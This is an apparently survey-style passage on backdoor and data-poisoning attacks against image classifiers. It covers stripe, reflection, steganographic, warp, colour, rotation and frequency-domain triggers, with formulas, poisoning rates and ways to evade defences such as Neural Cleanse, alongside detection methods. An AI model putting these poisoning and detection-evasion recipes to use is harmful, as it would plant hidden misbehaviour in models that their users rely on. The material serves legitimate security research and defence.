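Barni and colleagues matched the signal to the images. MNIST digits sit on a nearly uniform dark background, where a network can easily detect a slight gradient. In their tests on photographs of road signs, the network had difficulty detecting the gradient, so they used stripes instead.

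SIG is a clean-label attack that requires poisoning a large share of the target class. With a ramp of Δ = 30 in both training and testing, poisoning 40% of the target digit's images gave ASRs between 69% and 91%, depending on the digit. At 20%, ASRs ranged from 23% to 77%, and they dropped quickly at lower rates. Raising Δ to 80 at test time increased the ASRs for 40% poisoning to between 90% and 99%. Benign accuracy stayed above 97%.

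Road signs were more difficult. The team trained with stripes of Δ = 20 on 20% of the target class and raised the strength at test time. Between the weakest and strongest test signals, the ASR rose from 26% to 78% for a danger sign and from 52% to 93% for a prohibition sign. Those averages cover only the seven easiest of the fifteen classes to attack, so the averages across all fifteen must be lower.

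Refool, which Yunfei Liu and co-authors proposed in 2020, overlays a reflection in glass, which people are used to seeing in photographs. Its formula is T(x) = x + k ∗ r, where r is the reflected picture, k is a small grid of weights, and ∗ means sliding k across r to filter it. If k is a single number below 1, the overlay is a dimmed copy of r. A wider k blurs the reflection as if it were out of focus, and a k with two separate peaks creates the double image that thick glass produces. The reflection may be visible, but a person who notices it has an innocent explanation.

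### Hidden bits and optimised noise

Writing the trigger into the image's least significant bits changes the image far less than any of these overlays do. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, and flipping the last one changes the value by only one, for example from 142 (10001110) to 143 (10001111). In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) used this method to hide the word "Apple", repeated 100 times, in each poisoned image.

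The 500-character text takes up 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the text fills the last bit of every value and continues into the second-last bit of 928 of them. No value changes by more than 3 steps.

The attack starts from a finished network and retrains it on wrongly labelled images from one source class. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 4% of that class gave an ASR of 96.6%. On GTSRB, poisoning 22% gave 95.1%. On three pairs of road-sign classes, the team also relabelled images without hiding any text in them. The ASR was 0% to 2% without the text and 93% to 99% with it, so the network had learned to detect the changed bits.

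Li, Xue and colleagues also let an optimiser design the noise. Like the patches in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, the noise has to excite a chosen neuron, but it also has to stay small. The optimiser looks for the noise v that minimises:

θ‖A(v) − cA(v₀)‖₂ + λ‖v‖ₚ

Here v₀ is random starting noise and A is the output of the chosen neuron, the one in the second-last layer with the strongest connection to the target label. The first term pushes that output towards c times its starting value, with c = 10. The second term penalises the size of the noise, and the weights θ and λ balance the two. The optimiser first works mainly on the neuron's output, then on shrinking the noise.

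The choice of p determines how the noise spreads. With the L2 norm, the noise covers the whole image faintly. With L0, which counts changed pixels, it collects in a few places, and with L-infinity, its largest value is capped. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the L2 version exceeded 90% ASR at every strength tested. On GTSRB, it exceeded 80% only at strengths near the top of the range.

The paper presents these triggers as a way around Neural Cleanse, but its own test results are mixed. When the noise worked on images of every class, Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label for all three versions, though for two of them it also flagged one class that was not the target. Spreading the trigger out did not hide it, because Neural Cleanse does not have to recover the attacker's exact pattern to find the target label.

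The attacks evaded Neural Cleanse only when the team changed which classes they used. Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong classes when the attack used one source class and one target, and it flagged none when each of the 43 classes had a separate backdoor, because no class was unusually easy to reach.

### When the label is already correct

Trigger strength matters most in clean-label attacks, because the network can learn to classify the poisoned images without using the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested a small black-and-white corner patch on CIFAR-10. About 75 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work when their labels were wrong. With correct labels, poisoning 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 images produced an ASR above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

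To solve this, they tried two ways of making the content of the poisoned images harder to learn, so that the trigger became the easier clue.

One method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns lists of numbers into realistic pictures. It finds a list that reproduces an image of the target class and another that reproduces an image of a different class. It then generates a new picture from a list a fifth of the way from the first to the second.

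The other used adversarial examples. Within a fixed distance ε of the original image x, they searched for the image x′ with the largest loss:

x′ = argmax L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss of a separate, already trained model, and y is the correct label. The team set ε to 300 in L2 distance on the 0 to 255 scale, which is a root-mean-square change of about 5 across the 3,072 colour values. They checked examples by eye to make sure the labels still looked right, then added the patch.

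With only 75 poisoned images, the adversarial version had an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. It still worked, though less well, when the attacker computed the changes on a different type of network trained on different images.

The GAN version was weaker, which Turner and colleagues attribute to its blurry pictures. If a poisoned image has hardly any recognisable features, the model needs only a weak link between the trigger and the label to classify it. The clear features of a real test image then outweigh that link. Adding a little random noise to the poisoned images usually strengthened the attack and adding a lot ruined it, which fits this explanation.

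They also confirmed that the network relied on the trigger. During training, its loss on the adversarial poisoned images became low, but its loss on the same images without the patch stayed high.

The team made the patch fainter by raising or lowering pixel values by 16, 32 or 64 steps instead of overwriting them. These faint patches failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300 or more. Wherever the 16-step patch had an ASR above 20%, switching to the fully visible patch at test time raised it to almost 100%.

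*Narcissus* (2022) optimises the trigger instead of weakening the image. The attacker collects examples of the target class and trains a substitute model. An optimiser then finds a single noise pattern that makes this model more confident that the examples belong to their class. The noise acts like an exaggerated feature of the class, so learning it helps the network recognise the class even though the labels are correct.

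Narcissus alters at most 0.05% of the training data, which would be 25 images on CIFAR-10. Its reported ASR is 30 to 64 times that of earlier clean-label attacks. Since ASR can't exceed 100%, the earlier attacks must have scored about 3% or less in those comparisons. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how badly they fail with so few images than of how strong Narcissus is.

Narcissus did much worse in tests by Yang and colleagues. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a strength limit of 10 steps, its ASR was 0.5%, compared with 0.4% for SIG, 0.6% for Turner and colleagues' attack and 95.7% for the checkerboard. Turner and colleagues' attack and SIG both had far fewer poisoned images than they needed in their own papers. This was not true of Narcissus, so the strength limit or some other difference in the set-up probably explains its failure. Raising its trigger strength by half at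 test time increased its ASR only to 1.0%.

The checkerboard needs no substitute model or optimisation, and it also worked on other networks. With the same 20 images, its ASR was between 89% and 99% on four convolutional networks. The ASR was lower, at 50% and 36%, on two transformers trained from scratch. Transformers are networks that compare different parts of an image with each other.

On a 100-class ImageNet subset, the attack needed many more images. Poisoning 520 images, which made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class, gave an attack success rate of 83.8%. With 460 poisoned images, the rate fell to 59.2%.

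Using so few poisoned images also makes them harder to find. PoisonSpot, a defence designed for clean-label attacks, detected 5% of the 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean ones. A defender who knows the pattern can weaken the attack by estimating the checkerboard in each test image and subtracting it. This cut the ASR to 50.0%, but an attacker who doubled the pattern's strength at test time raised it back to 89.2%.

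Attackers can also choose which images to poison. *Wicked Oddities* points out that early clean-label attacks picked images at random, even though some contribute much more to the backdoor than others. This is one reason those attacks needed high poisoning rates.

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, a survey by Yasur, Lederer and colleagues (2026), compares 18 methods and finds a trend towards triggers that adapt to each image, such as noise generated by a neural network. It also proposes a standard format for reporting results, which the field needs, as the conflicting figures for Narcissus show.

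### What people notice, and when the pattern fails

Most claims about what people can see in these images rely on the researchers' own judgement or on similarity scores, not on tests with viewers. Chen, Liu and colleagues could clearly see a Hello Kitty watermark at a blend ratio of α = 0.2, but found noise at the same ratio hard to notice. People recognise a familiar outline even when it is faint, while noise looks like ordinary camera grain.

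Barni and colleagues judged the ramp invisible on MNIST at Δ = 40, and the stripes on road signs almost invisible at Δ = 20. For the hidden text on CIFAR-10, Li, Xue and colleagues measured an average LPIPS of 0.00014, compared with 0.0079 for a single bright pixel. The text makes changes of at most 3 steps, so people are very unlikely to see it. Software may still detect these patterns, and blending in particular leaves traces in an image's frequencies.

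These judgements mostly concern the training images, and the test images can look very different. With 115 poisoned images, the noise overlay reached its 97.4% ASR at a test α of 0.5, where half of every pixel's value comes from the noise. At a test α of 0.2, the ASR was only 53.7%. On a mid-grey area, the noise typically changes a pixel's value by 37 steps at α = 0.5 and by 15 at α = 0.2. An attacker who wants the test image to look clean as well has to poison more of the training set.

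Faint patterns stop working at different strengths. At a test α of 0.1, the noise overlay failed on most faces even with 1,154 noise images, while the cartoon succeeded on 93% of faces with half as many images. The hidden text worked at a fraction of the strength of either pattern, but shortening it made it much harder to learn. Retraining took 11 passes through the data with 600 characters and 300 passes with 200 characters.

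The checkerboard is the clearest example of a pattern becoming less effective as it gets fainter. On CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, cutting its strength from 10 steps to 4 in both training and testing lowered the ASR from 95.7% to 37.5%. On the ImageNet subset, the ASR was 89.0% at 18 steps and 50.3% at 12.

Much of that loss occurs because the pattern in the test image is weak, not because the model failed to learn it. When Yang and colleagues trained with a 4-step pattern on CIFAR-10 but tested with a 10-step one, the ASR was 95.9%. Even a single poisoned image with a 10-step checkerboard produced an ASR of 74.4%, which rose to 95.9% when the test pattern was 1.5 times as strong.

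## Can the trigger be a distortion instead of an added pattern?

A distortion only moves or recolours the pixels already in a picture, whereas a patch covers part of the picture and an overlay mixes in something from outside it. The attacker's secret is therefore a rule, such as bending the picture in a particular way or rotating it by 45 degrees. Such rules make effective triggers, often with attack success rates above 99%. But the faintest distortions need special training to stay hidden, and some of the others resemble everyday changes caused by cameras and lighting.

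### Why a patch search can miss a distortion

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger fits the patch formula, (1 − m)x + mp, with the same m and p for every image. A distortion does not fit that formula, because it changes each image differently. Bending a photograph slightly leaves a clear sky unchanged but alters the pixels along the edge of a roof, and edges are in different places in different photographs. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, describes this as a general weakness of methods that reconstruct triggers. Such methods assume a static pixel pattern and fail on models whose trigger is a change of image style.

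STRIP and saliency maps also have trouble detecting distortions. STRIP blends a second picture into the input, which disrupts a bend or a colour change, so the predictions vary much as they do for a clean image. A saliency map has no compact region to highlight, because a distortion affects the whole image.

All of this assumes the network has learned the distortion itself. If it has learned a simpler cue from the same images, a patch search can still work.

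### How WaNet bends an image

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a slight, smooth warp as the trigger. The attacker creates the warp once and applies it to every image:

1. Lay a coarse k × k grid over the image. At each grid point, draw two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for horizontal movement and one for vertical.
2. Divide all the numbers by their average absolute value, then multiply them by the strength s.
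3. Interpolate smoothly between the grid points to get a displacement for every pixel.
4. Clip any displacement that would reach outside the image, which would otherwise leave a blank border.
5. Build the new image by looking up each pixel's value at its displaced position in the old one. If that position falls between pixels, take a weighted average of its neighbours.

Suppose the random numbers were just 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.6. Their average absolute value is 0.6, so dividing by it gives 1.5, −0.5, 1 and −1. With s = 0.5, the displacements become 0.75, −0.25, 0.5 and −0.5. The real attack used k = 4, so 32 numbers define the whole trigger.

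If a pixel has the value 100 and its right-hand neighbour has the value 180, a warp that samples a quarter of the way towards the neighbour changes the pixel to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 180 = 120. If the neighbour is also 100, the pixel stays the same. The warp therefore alters edges and fine detail but leaves plain areas almost unchanged.

Nguyen and Tran avoided simpler transformations such as rotation because moving the camera also rotates, shifts and tilts the contents of a photograph. A triggered image could therefore look exactly like a clean one taken from another viewpoint.

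On CIFAR-10, the attack had a benign accuracy of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%. The ASR was also above 98% on MNIST, GTSRB and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The ASR dropped when k or s was too small, because the warped images then looked so much like clean ones that the network treated them as a few mislabelled examples.

### Making the network learn the warp

WaNet reached similar accuracy and ASR with ordinary poisoned training, but Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. The pattern it recovered for the target label was a small scatter of points. The network had learned traces that the resampling leaves in individual pixels, which a small added pattern could imitate.

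Nguyen and Tran's solution was a "noise mode", which also trains the network on other warps with the correct labels. During training, each image has a 10% chance of receiving the attacker's warp and the target label, and a 20% chance of receiving the same warp plus a random displacement at every pixel while keeping its correct label. The rest stay unchanged. Resampling leaves traces in both kinds of warped image, so those traces no longer predict the target label, and the network has to recognise the attacker's particular warp.

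With the noise mode, the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for "airplane" was large and looked like the one from a clean model. Neural Cleanse's score fell below the detection threshold on all four datasets. The CIFAR-10 network classified 93.55% of the noise-mode images correctly, but those images contained jittered versions of the attacker's own warp, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how the network would handle other smooth warps, such as the distortion from a wide-angle lens.

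The other defences did no better. Pruning never left benign accuracy much higher than the ASR. In a test of Spectral Signatures with 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, the scores of the two groups overlapped completely.

WaNet is designed for an attacker who controls the whole training process and hands over a finished model. In that setting the results were stable, with an average ASR of 99.4% across eight random warps on CIFAR-10. Others have found WaNet less reliable. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that, at a 5% poisoning rate, its ASR was 96.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 67.7% on GTSRB. Tajalli and colleagues saw a similar spread between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

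### Tests with viewers and a phone camera

To test whether people notice the warp, Nguyen and Tran took 25 road-sign images from GTSRB and mixed them with 25 triggered copies. They explained to 40 people how the attack worked and asked them to judge whether each image was genuine. They repeated this for a stamped patch, a blended overlay, SIG's stripes and Refool's reflections, collecting 2,000 answers for each.

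For WaNet, 28.0% of the answers were wrong, compared with 2.6% to 7.7% for the other four. The warp was much harder to spot than the older triggers, but people who knew what to look for still did much better than guessing, which would give 50% wrong answers. They mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine and 17.4% of the genuine signs for warped.

The signs they caught most often had a circle that was not quite round or a straight edge that curved slightly. Road signs may make the warp unusually easy to see, because people know what shape they should be. The same warp would probably be harder to notice on a dog or a tree.

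The team also displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the target label to 96% of the warped ones. The trigger survived the loss of quality from screen and camera. However, the attacker had to warp each image digitally before displaying it, so the test does not show how to put a warp on a real object.

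### Fewer colour levels

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, left every pixel in place and reduced the number of colour levels instead. The name refers to bits per pixel. The usual eight bits per colour value allow 256 levels. The attack rounds every value to the nearest level that d bits can represent:

T(x) = round(x/255 × (2ᵈ − 1)) / (2ᵈ − 1) × 255

The default is d = 5, which leaves 32 levels spaced about 8.2 pixel values apart. For a pixel value of 100, 100/255 × 31 is 12.16, which rounds to 12. Converting back gives 12/31 × 255 = 98.7, which is stored as 99. Rounding alone never changes a pixel value by more than about 4. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, the PSNR is about 40.6 dB, close to the 40.5 dB that Tajalli and colleagues measured for this trigger.

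Rounding can leave visible bands in a smooth gradient. Dithering hides them by passing each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. In a flat area of value 100, rounding alone would turn every pixel into 99. With dithering, about one pixel in six becomes 107, the next level up, so the area still averages 100.

It is difficult to teach a network to recognise a change this small. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training had trouble converging and left a backdoor that Neural Cleanse could detect. They therefore took full control of training and used contrastive learning, which pulls the internal features of some images together and pushes others apart. They computed adversarial examples aimed at the target label and used them as counterexamples. Training the network to reject those changes left the colour reduction as the feature to learn. WaNet's noise mode has much the same purpose.

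The resulting CIFAR-10 model had a benign accuracy of 94.54%, compared with 94.88% for a clean model, and an ASR of 99.91%. WaNet's trigger reached an ASR of 99.35% with the same training method. The ASR stayed high up to d = 6 but fell at d = 7, where rounding changes a value by at most one step.

Wang and colleagues repeated the viewer test with the same set-up:

| Trigger | Wrong answers, 2021 test | Wrong answers, 2022 test |
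|---|---|---|
| Stamped patch | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Blended overlay | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| SIG stripes | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Refool reflections | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| WaNet warp | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| BppAttack colour reduction | – | 49.4% |

The two tests gave similar results for the older triggers and for WaNet, which makes those results more believable. For BppAttack, people did no better than chance.

Software can detect the reduced colour depth that people miss, because every colour channel of a triggered image contains at most 32 different values, even after dithering. Wang and colleagues accept that a defence could detect the attack by checking colour depth.

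Their evidence that the backdoor resists removal is weaker. Retraining with NAD cut the ASR on GTSRB to 2.15%, but benign accuracy also fell, from 99.25% to 14.21%. They count this as resistance. An accuracy that low suggests the retraining itself went wrong, so we can't conclude much from this result about how firmly the backdoor is embedded.

### Colour shifts and photo filters

Larger distortions are easier to learn, and attackers can plant them through the training data alone. In Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, the trigger adds the same three numbers to every pixel:

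(p₁, p₂, p₃) → (p₁ + t₁, p₂ + t₂, p₃ + t₃)

The three components could be red, green and blue, but the main experiments used the coordinates of LUV, a colour system with one number for lightness and two for colour. The whole image becomes, for example, slightly warmer or darker.

A large shift looks unnatural and a small one is hard to learn, so the attack searches for a good compromise. It starts with 200 random shifts and adjusts them over 20 rounds, moving each towards its own best earlier version and the best shift found so far overall. To score a shift, it briefly trains a substitute network on poisoned data and measures the loss on the poisoned samples, which is low if the shift is easy to learn. The search also penalises shifts that change the images too much, as measured by PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

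The *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) gives the PSNR limit as 20 dB. That allows a typical change of about 25 steps per value, as large as the blended overlay in Tajalli and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues expected people to overlook the change because people recognise objects mainly by shape, and because a defender would not have the original image to compare. They did not test this with viewers.

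With 5% of the training set poisoned, the ASR was 97.6% on CIFAR-10, 99.7% on GTSRB and 98.2% on ImageNet. Randomly chosen shifts reached 92.0%, 91.3% and 87.1%, so most of the effect comes from the type of trigger and the search adds the rest. Benign accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 but fell from 71.7% to 69.1% on ImageNet.

Photo filters combine several colour changes. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used two Instagram filters as triggers. Nashville makes a picture yellowish and increases its contrast, and Gotham turns it into a high-contrast black-and-white image with a bluish tint. Both had ASRs of about 99% without reducing benign accuracy. *Kaleidoscope* designs a colour filter to suit a particular model, and its ASR in the physical world was above 84% under different lighting and camera angles. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*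 (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained a generator network to restyle the images.

Neural Cleanse, which searches for a patch, was worse at finding backdoors triggered by Instagram filters. Even with the full training set, it found only 17% to 33% of them in CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models, compared with 60% to 78% of the patch and noise backdoors in the same kinds of network. Trigger size was part of the problem, because Neural Cleanse also missed patches that covered more than 6% of the image.

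ABS did much better. It raises the output of one inner neuron at a time and looks for neurons that push the model towards a single class. It then reconstructs an input change that excites the suspicious neuron, and this change can transform the whole image. For the filter backdoors, the reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of clean images. Some clean networks also produced triggers that worked on up to 80%, including one that looked like a deer's antlers, so the gap between backdoored and clean networks was sometimes narrow. Still, a search that starts from the neurons can find a distortion that a search for small patches misses.

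### Rotation

A rotation trigger needs no image-editing skill. In *Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker rotates some training images by a fixed angle and gives them the target label. Rotating a square picture normally leaves black triangles in the corners, which a network could learn instead of the angle, so Wu and colleagues rotated a larger picture and then cropped it.

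They trained a GTSRB classifier to read rotated stop signs as 20 km/h speed limits. In a separate version, images of any class could carry the trigger:

| Trigger angle | ASR, stop signs, 0.01% poisoned | ASR, stop signs, 0.05% poisoned | ASR, all classes, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 14.7% | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| 30° | 62.0% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| 45° | 69.3% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| 90° | 64.8% | 92.5% | 80.5% |

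A poisoning rate of 0.01% is four images. That is enough to plant the backdoor because almost every stop sign in the training data is upright, so the network has no other examples of how to label a sign at 45°. This fits Flynn and colleagues' finding that triggers work best where the training images vary least. Benign accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's 97.7%.

The attack also worked on a real stop sign, which the team turned by hand and photographed. With a 45° rotation as the trigger and a 0.05% poisoning rate, the model misclassified 94% of the photographs, although its poisoned training images had all been rotated digitally.

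Neural Cleanse did not flag any of the rotation models. The defences that inspect training data gave erratic results. On GTSRB with a 90° trigger, Activation Clustering removed more than 98% of the poisoned images in four runs and none in a fifth, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

Rotation and colour shifts got past Neural Cleanse after ordinary training, unlike WaNet and BppAttack. One likely reason is that they change the image more. When a distortion is very faint, the network may find it easiest to learn the traces left in individual pixels, which a small pattern can reproduce. A large rotation or colour shift gives the network an obvious feature of the whole image to learn.

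### When ordinary images set off the backdoor

Ordinary photographs almost never contain the attacker's patch, but they are often slightly tilted or tinted. A backdoor triggered by tilt or tint can therefore make the classifier mislabel images that nobody has tampered with.

Wu and colleagues explain the problem for rotation with a simple model. Suppose that the tilt of clean images follows a bell curve centred on 0° with standard deviation σ. The poisoned images follow the same curve centred on the trigger angle β and make up a fraction ρ of the data. For an image tilted by x degrees, the odds that it is poisoned are then:

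odds = ρ/(1 − ρ) × exp(β(2x − β)/(2σ²))

An ideal classifier would give the target label a probability that matches these odds. With σ = 5°, ρ = 1% and a trigger of 15°, that probability is 4% at a tilt of 10°, 48% at 15° and 95% at 20°. The trigger works only about half the time at its own angle, because a naturally tilted clean image is about as likely at 15° as a poisoned one. With a 45° trigger, the probability reaches 50% at about 25°, far beyond the usual tilt.

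The formula also shows why tests on clean images can be falsely reassuring. With the 15° trigger, the probability passes 50% at a tilt of about 15.2°. When σ is 5°, only about 0.1% of clean images tilt that far in the attacker's direction. If the user then mounts the camera less carefully and σ doubles to 10°, about 6% do.

The experimental results match the main predictions. The 15° backdoor in the GTSRB classifier worked best at 20°. The 30° backdoor had an ASR of at least 50% at every angle tested from 25° to 45°. Training with random rotations of up to 45° in either direction moved the range of the 30° backdoor to between 65° and 80° but did not remove the backdoor.

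Wu and colleagues got their clearest measurement of the damage to unrotated objects from an object detector, a model that finds and labels several things in one picture. They trained it to label rotated bottles as people. A clean detector found 85.7% of upright bottles, while one trained with 5% poisoning and a 15° trigger found 58.3%. Triggers of 30° or more did not cause this drop.

An attacker can avoid most accidental activations by choosing a large angle, but a sign at 45° looks odd. Xu and colleagues tried to make the backdoor respond more precisely to a small angle, using an idea similar to WaNet's noise mode. Their trigger was a 16° rotation. They also rotated every other training image by a random angle of up to 10° in either direction and kept its correct label, so that the network would learn to ignore smaller tilts.

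The ASR was 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on GTSRB, and a version that shifted images six pixels to the right did about as well. Xu and colleagues do not mention filling in the empty borders that rotation and shifting leave, and those borders may have helped the attack in the digital tests. Angles close to 16° still set off the backdoor fairly often, a problem they left for later work. They report a poisoning rate of 5%, but making the trigger precise requires the attacker to alter practically the whole training set.

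There is less evidence for colour triggers. Jiang and colleagues did not check whether clean photographs with a natural tint activate their backdoor. Their most relevant test was of a defence that adds a random colour shift to every incoming image. The defence helped only when the shift happened to point away from the trigger. In other cases, it sometimes raised the ASR and lowered accuracy on clean images. The shift may have moved some of those clean images close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor, but the paper does not report which labels they received.

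The *Color Backdoor* appendix describes a test in which an iPhone flashlight served as the trigger, with an attack success rate above 98%. A street lamp or a camera's colour correction might therefore activate such a backdoor by chance. Popular filters carry a similar risk, since many people apply them to their photographs before sharing them.

Accidental activation harms users, but it can also reveal the attack. A defender who suspects a rotation backdoor can rotate clean images through a range of angles and check the predictions. A clean model will also misclassify some rotated images, but if a large share of them switch to the same label within a narrow range of angles, the model deserves a closer look. The same test works for colour shifts, but each shift has three components, so there are many more combinations to try.

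## What do triggers look like in the frequency domain?

A program that measures how much of an image is coarse shading (low frequencies) and how much is fine detail (high frequencies) can easily detect some triggers that people overlook. Most patches, overlays and noise patterns add fine detail that photographs rarely contain. Attackers have responded by choosing the frequencies of their triggers deliberately, and some recent triggers have spectra similar to those of clean images.

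### Splitting an image into waves

Any greyscale image is a sum of wave patterns. A low-frequency wave changes slowly across the image, like a soft shadow, while a high-frequency wave switches between light and dark every pixel or two. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) calculates how much of each wave the image contains. Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, give a formula that, for an N × N image with pixel values f(i, j), becomes:

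F(u, v) = c(u) c(v) Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i, j) cos[π(i + ½)u/N] cos[π(j + ½)v/N]

The frequencies u and v, one for each direction, run from 0 to N − 1. The scaling factor c is √(1/N) at frequency 0 and √(2/N) elsewhere. Each F(u, v) is a coefficient, and its square is the energy at that frequency. The transform loses no information, because an inverse formula rebuilds the image exactly.

A row of four pixels needs only one of the two sums:

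| Pixels | F(0) | F(1) | F(2) | F(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0 (one bright pixel) | 50.0 | 65.3 | 50.0 | 27.1 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 (slow gradient) | 50.0 | −22.3 | 0 | −1.6 |

The two rows have the same total brightness, so F(0) is the same. The bright pixel spreads its energy over all four frequencies, while the gradient has 99.9% of its energy in the lowest two.

One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 frequency coefficients, from (0, 0), which reflects average brightness, to (31, 31), which represents the finest pattern. Yang and colleagues' single-pixel checkerboard has about two thirds of its energy in (31, 31).

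Photographs are much more like the gradient. Their energy falls off with frequency f roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency cuts the energy to about a quarter. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park et al., 2021) explains that this happens because colours mostly change gradually across a picture and sharp edges are scarce.

### Why most triggers add fine detail

Zeng and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 face photographs, with and without triggers. They tested eight triggers from earlier attacks, and all of them added strong high-frequency energy.

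Like a single bright pixel, a patch is small and has hard edges, so it contains waves of every frequency. Optimised noise is high-frequency because it differs sharply from one pixel to the next.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the high frequencies in blended images to the mixing of two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels differ more. That is probably only part of the reason. The DCT of a blend is the same blend of the two pictures' DCTs, so mixing two smooth photographs should produce little high-frequency content. The overlay they tested was the Hello Kitty cartoon, whose hard outlines contain plenty of fine detail.

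The eighth trigger was a fake facial feature, such as a smile, produced by a generative adversarial network. These networks build an image by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which leaves high-frequency traces even when the image looks natural.

### A detector trained on generic damage

Zeng and colleagues used this to build a detector that needs neither the classifier nor an example of the attacker's trigger. They damaged copies of clean images in five ways: adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise or a shadow, or faintly blending in another image. They then trained a small network to tell the DCTs of clean images from those of damaged ones. For face images 224 pixels wide, a linear model was enough.

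The detector caught an average of 98.5% of triggered images across CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the face set. Its lowest rate on CIFAR-10 was 90.5%, for the BadNets white square. A detector trained on raw pixels instead of DCT coefficients caught 1.38% of those squares. Both forms contain the same information, so the gap comes from how easily a network can learn from each.

False alarms matter as much as detections, because triggered images are rare in practice. Half of the test images were clean, so the reported accuracies imply that the CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean images. In a batch of 10,000 images with 100 triggered images, it would flag about 98 of the triggered images and 228 clean ones.

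The detector was much less accurate on unfamiliar images. Without any tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector still caught 96% to 100% of triggered road signs from GTSRB, but its overall accuracy fell to about 68% because it wrongly flagged about 63% of the clean signs. It had learned how much fine detail is normal for CIFAR-10 images, and road signs have a different amount.

Tuning on 100 clean road signs and 100 damaged copies raised accuracy to 89–94% for six of the seven triggers, but detection of the blended overlay fell from 96% to 46%. Zeng and colleagues blame the large difference between the two datasets, since the same kind of tuning worked better on a set of Chinese road signs.

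### Smooth triggers

Blurring a trigger removes its high frequencies, but it also removes the hard edges that make patches easy to learn. Zeng and colleagues blurred random patches and natural images with a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes across an image and removes abrupt ones. The average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was only 75.5%, and benign accuracy fell to 76.3%, compared with 85.5% for a clean model.

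They therefore searched for a trigger that is smooth and also easy to learn. In simplified form, the task has two levels:

- Outer level: choose the trigger δ that minimises Σ L(x + δ, t; θ) + λΩ(δ)
- Inner level: θ are the weights that minimise Σ L(x, y; θ) + Σ L(x + δ, t; θ)

L is the classifier's loss, y is the correct label, and t is the target label. Ω measures how rough the trigger is, and λ is the weight on Ω. The inner level trains a classifier on clean and poisoned images, and the outer level improves the trigger for that classifier.

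An exact solution would require retraining the classifier after every small change to δ, so the team approximated it using a single trained clean classifier and working through the images one by one. For each image that did not yet receive the target label, they computed a small change that pushed it towards that label, blurred the change and added it to the trigger. They also switched the target to whichever label the trigger most often produced.

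With 10% of the training set poisoned, the resulting trigger had an ASR of 97.3% and a benign accuracy of 84.5%. The network reached an ASR of about 95% within one pass through the data, when its accuracy on the training images was still below 30%. Part of this success may not come from the poisoning, because the search looks for a pattern that already fools a clean classifier, so the trigger is also an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

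Smooth triggers weakened the detector, but it still caught 55% of them on GTSRB. Zeng and colleagues first retrained their CIFAR-10 detector on blurred patches, but it then recognised only the patches it had seen. Retraining on the optimised smooth trigger worked better. The detector was 82.5% accurate on that trigger and caught 89.4% of images with blurred triggers it had never seen, so a defender who expects smooth triggers doesn't need the attacker's own. The detector probably generalised because the optimised trigger is the hardest to tell from clean images. Rejecting the flagged images cut the smooth trigger's overall ASR to 19.7%.

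### Writing a trigger into chosen coefficients

FTrojan, the attack that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, proposed, changes the coefficients directly:

1. Convert the image from red, green and blue to YUV, a system with one channel for brightness (Y) and two for colour (U and V). People are less sensitive to changes in the colour channels.
2. Divide U and V into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and apply the DCT to each block.
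3. Add a fixed amount to a middle frequency, (15, 15), and to the highest one, (31, 31).
4. Reverse the DCT and convert the image back.

The amount added to a coefficient is 30 for small images and 50 for large ones. Adding 30 to one coefficient changes a value in the U or V channel by at most 30 × 2/32, or about 1.9 steps, according to the DCT formula.

Adding a constant to a coefficient is the same as adding a fixed wave to the pixels. FTrojan's trigger is therefore similar to SIG's stripes, but its waves are much finer and are in the colour channels. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FTrojan's PSNR was 40.9 dB, compared with 25.2 dB for SIG. At a 5% poisoning rate, FTrojan's ASR was above 99% on all five datasets, and benign accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points.

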